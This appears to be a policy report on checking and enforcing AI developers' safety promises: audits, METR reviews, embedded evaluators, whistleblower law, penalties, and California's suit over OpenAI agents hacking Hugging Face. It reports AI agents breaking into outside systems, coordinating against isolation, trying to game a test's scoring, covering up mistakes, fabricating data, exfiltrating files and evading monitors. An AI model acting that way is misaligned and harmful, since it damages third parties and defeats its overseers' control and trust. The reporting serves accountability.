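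xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, so on that measure the company kept its promise. But Gallagher calls the figure an "honesty rate", apparently by mistake, since the limit concerns lying. If the model had been honest only 49 percent of the time, it could have lied 51 percent of the time and broken the limit. With a margin of one point, a single wrong word can reverse the result. The watchdog should also ask how much the score varies between runs, because a model that lies 49 percent of the time in one run could easily exceed 50 percent in the next.

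Journalists can make an allegation look more certain than it is. After publishing Nolan's article on GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher in the article. Many people read only the headline, so the watchdog should say in its first sentence whether it has found a breach or is alleging one.

Choosing which promises to check can also mislead. Watchtower records changes and violations, and Gallagher concludes from recent cases that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. That may be true, but a list of failures can't show how often companies keep their promises. For example, checking only GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment safeguards would miss the misuse safeguards that OpenAI did add. Checking every promise for every major release would take much longer and produce mostly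 uninteresting results, but it would show whether companies break one promise in three or one in 30.

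## Checking claims that published documents cannot settle

A watchdog that checked every promise for every major release would still have to mark many unverifiable. OpenAI may have protected GPT-5.3-Codex's weights exactly as its system card described, but outsiders cannot confirm this from published documents. According to ARI, SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI fears that the state will act only in fairly egregious cases.

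Three kinds of claim are especially hard to check from documents:

| Claim | What readers can't see | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights are secure | Whether the controls work, and whether anyone has already got past them | Attempts by hired experts to steal the weights; access logs; records of past incidents |
| The company ran a test as described | Whether it used the version it named, or left out bad results | An outsider who repeats some of the tests and reads the logs |
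| Staff follow the framework | Whether anyone skipped a step or ignored a warning | Release checklists, records of decisions, interviews and whistleblowers |

A company can also make honest mistakes in what it discloses about itself. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

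### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as "rigorous third-party verification" of its safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company. Auditors who carefully test one model learn little about the company's risks if its staff are using a more dangerous model internally.

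Because some audits look much harder than others, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
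| 2. Moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power and decisions; past incidents; staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; all models; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
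| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company reports that its biology filter stopped 97 of 100 attacks. A level 1 auditor can attack the filter and see whether it is roughly that good. A level 2 auditor can read the test logs and may discover that the company ran the test four times and reported the best result. A level 3 auditor may find that the company uses another model internally with no filter. If the company has falsified the logs, it may take a level 4 audit to find out.

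Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. The top level is based partly on arms control, and they suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

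Cost is a weak objection to the first two levels. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for SB 53's full duties, would spend about 0.2 percent of that revenue on a $1 million audit. Finding enough qualified auditors is harder, as is persuading companies to share their secrets with them. Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when the company changes something important.

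### What METR disputed in a risk report

In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but it did not accept Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. The model already scored near the top on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

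According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the survey participants believed the model met this threshold. Unlike the public, METR saw the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for faster research.

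The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 would have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 40 percent or zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write their own number.

Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, but didn't do the same for people whose answers implied little risk. Four of the five then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

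METR also thought Anthropic was asking the wrong question. It argued that AI could greatly speed up research while people still directed the work, and that this might be dangerous long before a model could replace a researcher. METR's November investigation seemed to support this objection, because it attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI even though the company's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

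METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR also couldn't check some things. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was likely but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private.

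The review ran from 6 March to 8 May. By then, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and made no redactions. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey.

### More access and more redactions

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next Risk Report, which came out in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

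The other review was part of the November investigation, for which METR had much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined data on training and computing power and saw results from unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

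According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the public therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and its own researchers weren't sure how to interpret the data. Outsiders can't tell which of them had the better argument.

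Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a legitimate worry, since a faster race would increase the risks METR was studying. But when the details are redacted, deeper access may give one outside group more evidence while everyone else has to rely on that group's judgment.

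### Laws that support auditing

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of whether they comply with their own frameworks. This addresses ARI's complaint about verification, at least for companies that Illinois covers. The audits don't help with vague or weak promises, since an auditor could truthfully report that the company had kept them.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Companies would then have a good reason to invite an auditor in, but also a reason to look for the most lenient one. AB 1405, as introduced, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct.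 The public would then know who the auditors are, but not whether they are competent. The licences that a state panel recommended in November 2026 could go further if auditors had to pass a test of skill to get one.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, which would make lenient audits riskier for the auditor, but it would need its own expert staff to recognise a lenient audit.

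### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, usually, the architecture of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. These terms are clearly better than those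 of the February review.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, does narrower work and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An intermediate tier would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval, again subject to redactions.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes two security specialists who disagree about the arrangement's value. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. John Strand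 of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped other developers would follow. Krell is probably right that six people will miss a lot. But they can choose which records to read, and staff who don't know what they will choose next have some reason to keep all the records in order.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, as described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

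- Apollo Research will spend four months, with a team of six, assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
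- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks these are good partners doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can speak only to certain people, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. That last omission matters most for SB 53, which makes breaking those commitments illegal. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the METR project extremely narrow, though he thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

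Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer said her team had skipped a safety check, and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo would need a log or a second source. Otherwise it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

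Even a narrow project can find real faults. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. Readers would not have learned of these weaknesses from a company's statement that it monitors its models.

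### Employees as a source

Employees often know things that an evaluator wouldn't think to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who files one monthly updates on what the company is doing about the problem.

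SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who maintains servers and notices an unprotected copy of the model weights might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law to the government, but some dangerous practices are legal. "Illusion" seems too strong because SB 53 does protect safety staff, but other people are also likely to see something wrong.

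The act protects their reports only when made to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list journalists, watchdogs or outside evaluators.

That gap became important in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

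Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be less frank with Apollo or METR. In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would help only if staff believed the interviews would stay private.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He argued that periodic failures were inevitable when developers released systems, found problems and then strengthened the safeguards, and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy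 airports, with layers of backup and slower planning.

Robinson knew how OpenAI produced its reports far better than any outside reader, so his criticism deserves weight. But he was criticising the company's culture more than a particular breach. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as writing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". A regulator can't easily fine a company for its culture. Robinson also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak out was his alone. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators.

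His essay may be most useful as a guide to where an auditor should look. If launches were too rushed for careful work, decision records from the weeks before each one should show it.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Evaluators have to persuade the public that they would report bad news. The most obvious threat to their independence is money. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's fees soon. It still needs developers' cooperation, and a company that disliked one review could refuse to take part in the next.

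Anthropic is paying for the work of another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions call for evaluators that hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture may be too large to depend on one client, but it could still lose a partner over a harsh report.

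Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and at level 3 they also want someone other than the audited company to pay. A common fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would be one way to do this and would also prevent a company from punishing a critical auditor by withholding the fee.

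A levy wouldn't stop companies from choosing friendly auditors or harmless questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own evaluators and agree with them on the scope. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report on its own, but it hadn't when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A regulator that assigned auditors would remove more of this conflict of interest, if it knew enough to choose well.

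The right to publish may matter even more. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could withdraw without anyone disclosing it, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, readers would have seen only the other four and thought the industry safer than it was. METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Anthropic's October terms are much better because METR can publish an unfavourable finding even if the company objects.

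Companies have reasons to limit what evaluators see. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but someone trying to steal a developer's secrets might well target its evaluators first. Anthropic addresses part of this risk by keeping the work of the six embedded evaluators separate from other METR staff who collaborate with the company.

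The people who build, test and write policy about frontier models also come from a small circle. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before turning to auditing. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now evaluate developers and stand to gain if audits become common. Former insiders know where problems are likely to be, and Balesni and Robinson show that they can criticize an old employer harshly. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has more reason to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These would make it harder to recruit in a field already short of auditors, but without them someone could negotiate a job with a company while judging whether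 it is safe.

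## Acting on a finding through publicity, regulators and courts

A watchdog that finds a broken promise can't fine the company or stop a release. It has to persuade somebody who can, and the people with that power need different things from it.

| Who can act | What they need | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clear finding and documents that readers can check | Damage the company's reputation |
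| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | A large developer's breach of the law or of its own framework | Seek a fine |
| State attorneys general, under consumer-protection law | A misleading statement, or an unfair or illegal business practice | Seek penalties, repayment and court orders |
| The European AI Office | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Demand information, examine the model, impose a fine, restrict or withdraw the model |
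| Investors | A false statement that affected what they paid, and a loss | Sue, or put pressure on the board |
| Business customers | A broken contract, or doubts about the supplier | Sue, ask for evidence or buy elsewhere |

Suppose a developer's framework promises 20 working days of outside testing before each release, and a watchdog finds that one model got only five. A journalist can report this the same day. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer made the promise, released the model and allowed only five days of testing. A shareholder who sued would also have to prove that the false promise cost her money, which is unlikely if the model caused no trouble.

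Publicity is the quickest route, and it can produce an answer that the watchdog couldn't get alone. OpenAI explained its view of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy to a Fortune reporter after the Midas Project alleged a breach. But a company can also deny the allegation and wait for reporters to lose interest.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's disclosure duties. The public can't sue over them, as the National Law Review explains, although safety staff can sue an employer that retaliates against them. The Midas Project therefore couldn't take its allegations against OpenAI to court under SB 53. It could send the attorney general a dated copy of the framework, the relevant passage of the model report and the company's reply, but he can decline to act without giving a reason.

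Consumer-protection law covers many more companies and kinds of conduct than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive anyone. But a phrase such as "robust safeguards" is hard to prove false. SB 53 works better against a broken promise because it applies even if no customer read the framework. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, which a watchdog usually hasn't.

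Groups can still try other legal claims. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade press report. Such a broad demand is harder to win in court than a complaint about one missing test result.

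The European AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Anyone can write to the office, but under the AI Act only companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model. A watchdog would probably do best to take its finding to one of these companies or scientists. The office can then ask the developer for documents, and can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer even if the model complies with the act. The act doesn't require the office to announce such a request, so the public may never learn about it.

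### What the penalties amount to

A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $38,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties with that.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 26 to 79 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 4 seconds |
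| Florida's deceptive-practices law | $10,000 per violation | 16 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

For this company the EU maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. Florida used its figure when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

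The maximum penalty under state law depends on what counts as one violation. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. It doesn't specify whether a model report that omits four required summaries is one violation or four. If a court accepted the Midas Project's September complaint about three OpenAI releases, the maximum would be $3 million if it counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted four missing summaries in each report separately.

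Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can depend heavily on how a court counts violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high mostly because the company had distributed so many misleading communications; the trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 for each. An AI developer that made one false safety claim to a million Californians could in principle owe up to $2.5 billion if the court counted each recipient, though a judge could set a much lower figure. If the court counted the claim once, the developer would owe at most $2,500.

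A company can also weigh a fine against the cost of keeping its promise. Suppose the missing 15 days of testing would have delayed a model that brings in a tenth of the company's revenue. Three weeks of those sales are worth about $115 million. The company might never be fined, and even a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't make the delay worthwhile.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can matter more than a fine. A judge could order a developer to monitor its agents in a specified way, and the company couldn't pay to ignore it. The order would also replace a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" with a duty that somebody can check. Bad publicity can also cost more than a fine if large customers leave, but a developer with few good rivals may not lose many.

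### How the Hugging Face attack became public

OpenAI didn't disclose the attack on Hugging Face at first because it didn't know about it. According to its technical report, published in August, its agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day. No disclosure law can make a company report something it hasn't noticed, so the first disclosure depended on Hugging Face detecting the attack.

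In its interim report, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published outside findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had described the incident in its July announcement as the work of an agent, so the new reports gave readers a much better idea of its scale.

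METR also questioned the usual explanation for the attack. In a 3 August letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general had written that the agent was trying to steal an answer key to cheat on its test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A regulator who has read both accounts might ask OpenAI for different records, such as what the agents were told about scoring.

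On 16 September, OpenAI promised to report misaligned behaviour by its models "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI described six cases that day. Mother Jones reported that in some of them, models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but said the interactions were not breaches.

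Outsiders still saw only a small part of what the companies knew. Mother Jones cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around monitors or other controls. Most were not public, and none of the undisclosed ones was known to have caused tangible harm. Reuters noted that developers often disclosed break-outs weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

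### From a letter to a lawsuit

The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August quoted its announcement's description of the tests and asked it to preserve records in 11 categories, including earlier intrusions, safety procedures and staff complaints. If OpenAI destroyed relevant records and a lawsuit followed, a judge could penalise it. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could run them safely, and that it protect whistleblowers. OpenAI could refuse these demands and wait to be sued, because they were not court orders.

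None of the 15 states had a frontier disclosure law, and they relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes unrelated to AI safety frameworks. A public disclosure can therefore be useful outside the state that requires it. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not have reached these states.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. According to MLex (2026), the office wanted to find out whether the company's controls had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

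California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in early September. He already had some influence over the company because he had approved its 2025 restructuring in return for binding security commitments. One required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. An agreement like this can be more specific than a statute, but a state can negotiate one only when a company needs its approval.

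Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September and announced it on 1 October (Grande, 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). An OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to providing information about the incident and its response, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

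Bonta and OpenAI later disagreed about how much the company had provided. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reported that Bonta's complaint described the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief an investigator several times without handing over the records the investigator wants. Bonta sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement.

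### What California pleaded

Bonta sued under two older laws rather than SB 53's own penalty clause. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could in principle include SB 53 breaches in that claim. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the unfair-competition claim as concerning misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and doesn't mention SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

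The older laws have practical advantages. The attack on Hugging Face reportedly fell outside SB 53's incident-reporting rules, and its penalty clause provides for fines rather than court orders. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices and pay $2,500 per violation.

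The penalties could be trivial. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total $400,000. The state could seek far more by counting the people who received misleading statements, but it would have to show which statements reached them. IBTimes UK also points out that the 80 cases were OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

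The nuisance claim doesn't require deception. A public nuisance harms or interferes with a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever caused it to remove the danger. Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that one attack on one company is not a public nuisance. The state would then need the other incidents, such as alleged access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, to show that the danger was wider and continuing.

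California Attorney General Rob Bonta uses OpenAI's public statements to support the state's case. He alleges that the company misleadingly assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He cites its admission that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as evidence of poor monitoring. He also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which supports his argument that the attack was foreseeable.

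In early November, OpenAI published a report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited it in the complaint less than two weeks later, according to the Associated Press. The finding helps him show that OpenAI knew about the danger, but he needs older documents to show what the company knew in July.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could help in two ways, according to Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that the public may not get that account if the two sides settle before trial. A settlement could require OpenAI to publish one, but the state would have to ask for it.

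OpenAI's main public defence is that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining that company too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The defence doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests, but it does raise a fair question about whether the state will treat similar conduct at other companies the same way. If the state doesn't, developers may conclude that they are safest attracting less attention than OpenAI did.

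### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

A company with an embarrassing near miss has to weigh the cost of disclosing it against the risk of someone discovering it anyway. Suppose disclosure would add $10 million to its expected legal costs, while exposure after a cover-up would cost $30 million. The company expects to save money by keeping quiet unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in three. If a safe harbour cut the cost of disclosure to $2 million, that threshold would fall to about 7 percent. Better protection for whistleblowers would also encourage disclosure by making discovery more likely.

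Some of OpenAI's statements deserve more protection than others. If the state punishes a company for falsely telling the public that its tests are under constant oversight, other companies have a reason to check such claims before making them. But punishing a company for publishing research on how hard models are to supervise would discourage the publication of research that other developers need. Bonta relies on both kinds of statement, though he uses the research as evidence and doesn't claim that publishing it was wrong. That distinction may not reassure a cautious company lawyer.

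Companies could also respond by looking less carefully. Anthropic found a fourth break-in only after it searched its records again for METR, and a company that never searches has fewer incidents to disclose or hand over to a state. Kolt and colleagues had a similar worry about testing. One allegation in the California suit gives companies a reason to look. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and if a court holds a company responsible for missing such signs, it will be harder for the company to defend itself by saying it didn't know.

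Other parts of the law already deal with this problem. California's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies don't avoid repairs for fear of lawsuits. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

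A legislature could combine these ideas for AI by barring states from using a timely and complete incident report to prove that the developer was at fault. States could still prove the same facts from logs and testimony. The protection should not cover false reassurances, late reports or the conduct itself. A developer could still lose a case like California's, but not because it had explained an accident honestly. Investigators would have more work to do, which would be a burden for a small enforcement office.

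### Pressure on the watchdogs

Lawsuits can also burden the people who read the disclosures. In 2025, while defending itself against a suit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home at dinner time. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting in the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the company had asked his group to identify everyone it had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

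Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. He said the filing raised questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He also said that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission at the time, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good and that he was taking a risk by saying so.

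Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Encode's funding, because Encode had chosen to take part in the case. It is weaker for messages about a state bill, which had little to do with Musk's claims, and for groups that had filed nothing. Even if OpenAI did not mean to intimidate anyone, a small non-profit has to find a lawyer, search its records and perhaps argue about the request in court. If that takes 100 hours at $500 an hour, it costs $50,000, which OpenAI would take in within two minutes at revenues of $20 billion a year.

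The threat to sources may do more harm than the cost. A former employee who tells a watchdog about a skipped test can't be sure the watchdog can keep her name from the company. California strongly protects journalists from having to name their sources, but a research or advocacy group may have to argue that it counts as a publisher. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover conversations with watchdogs.

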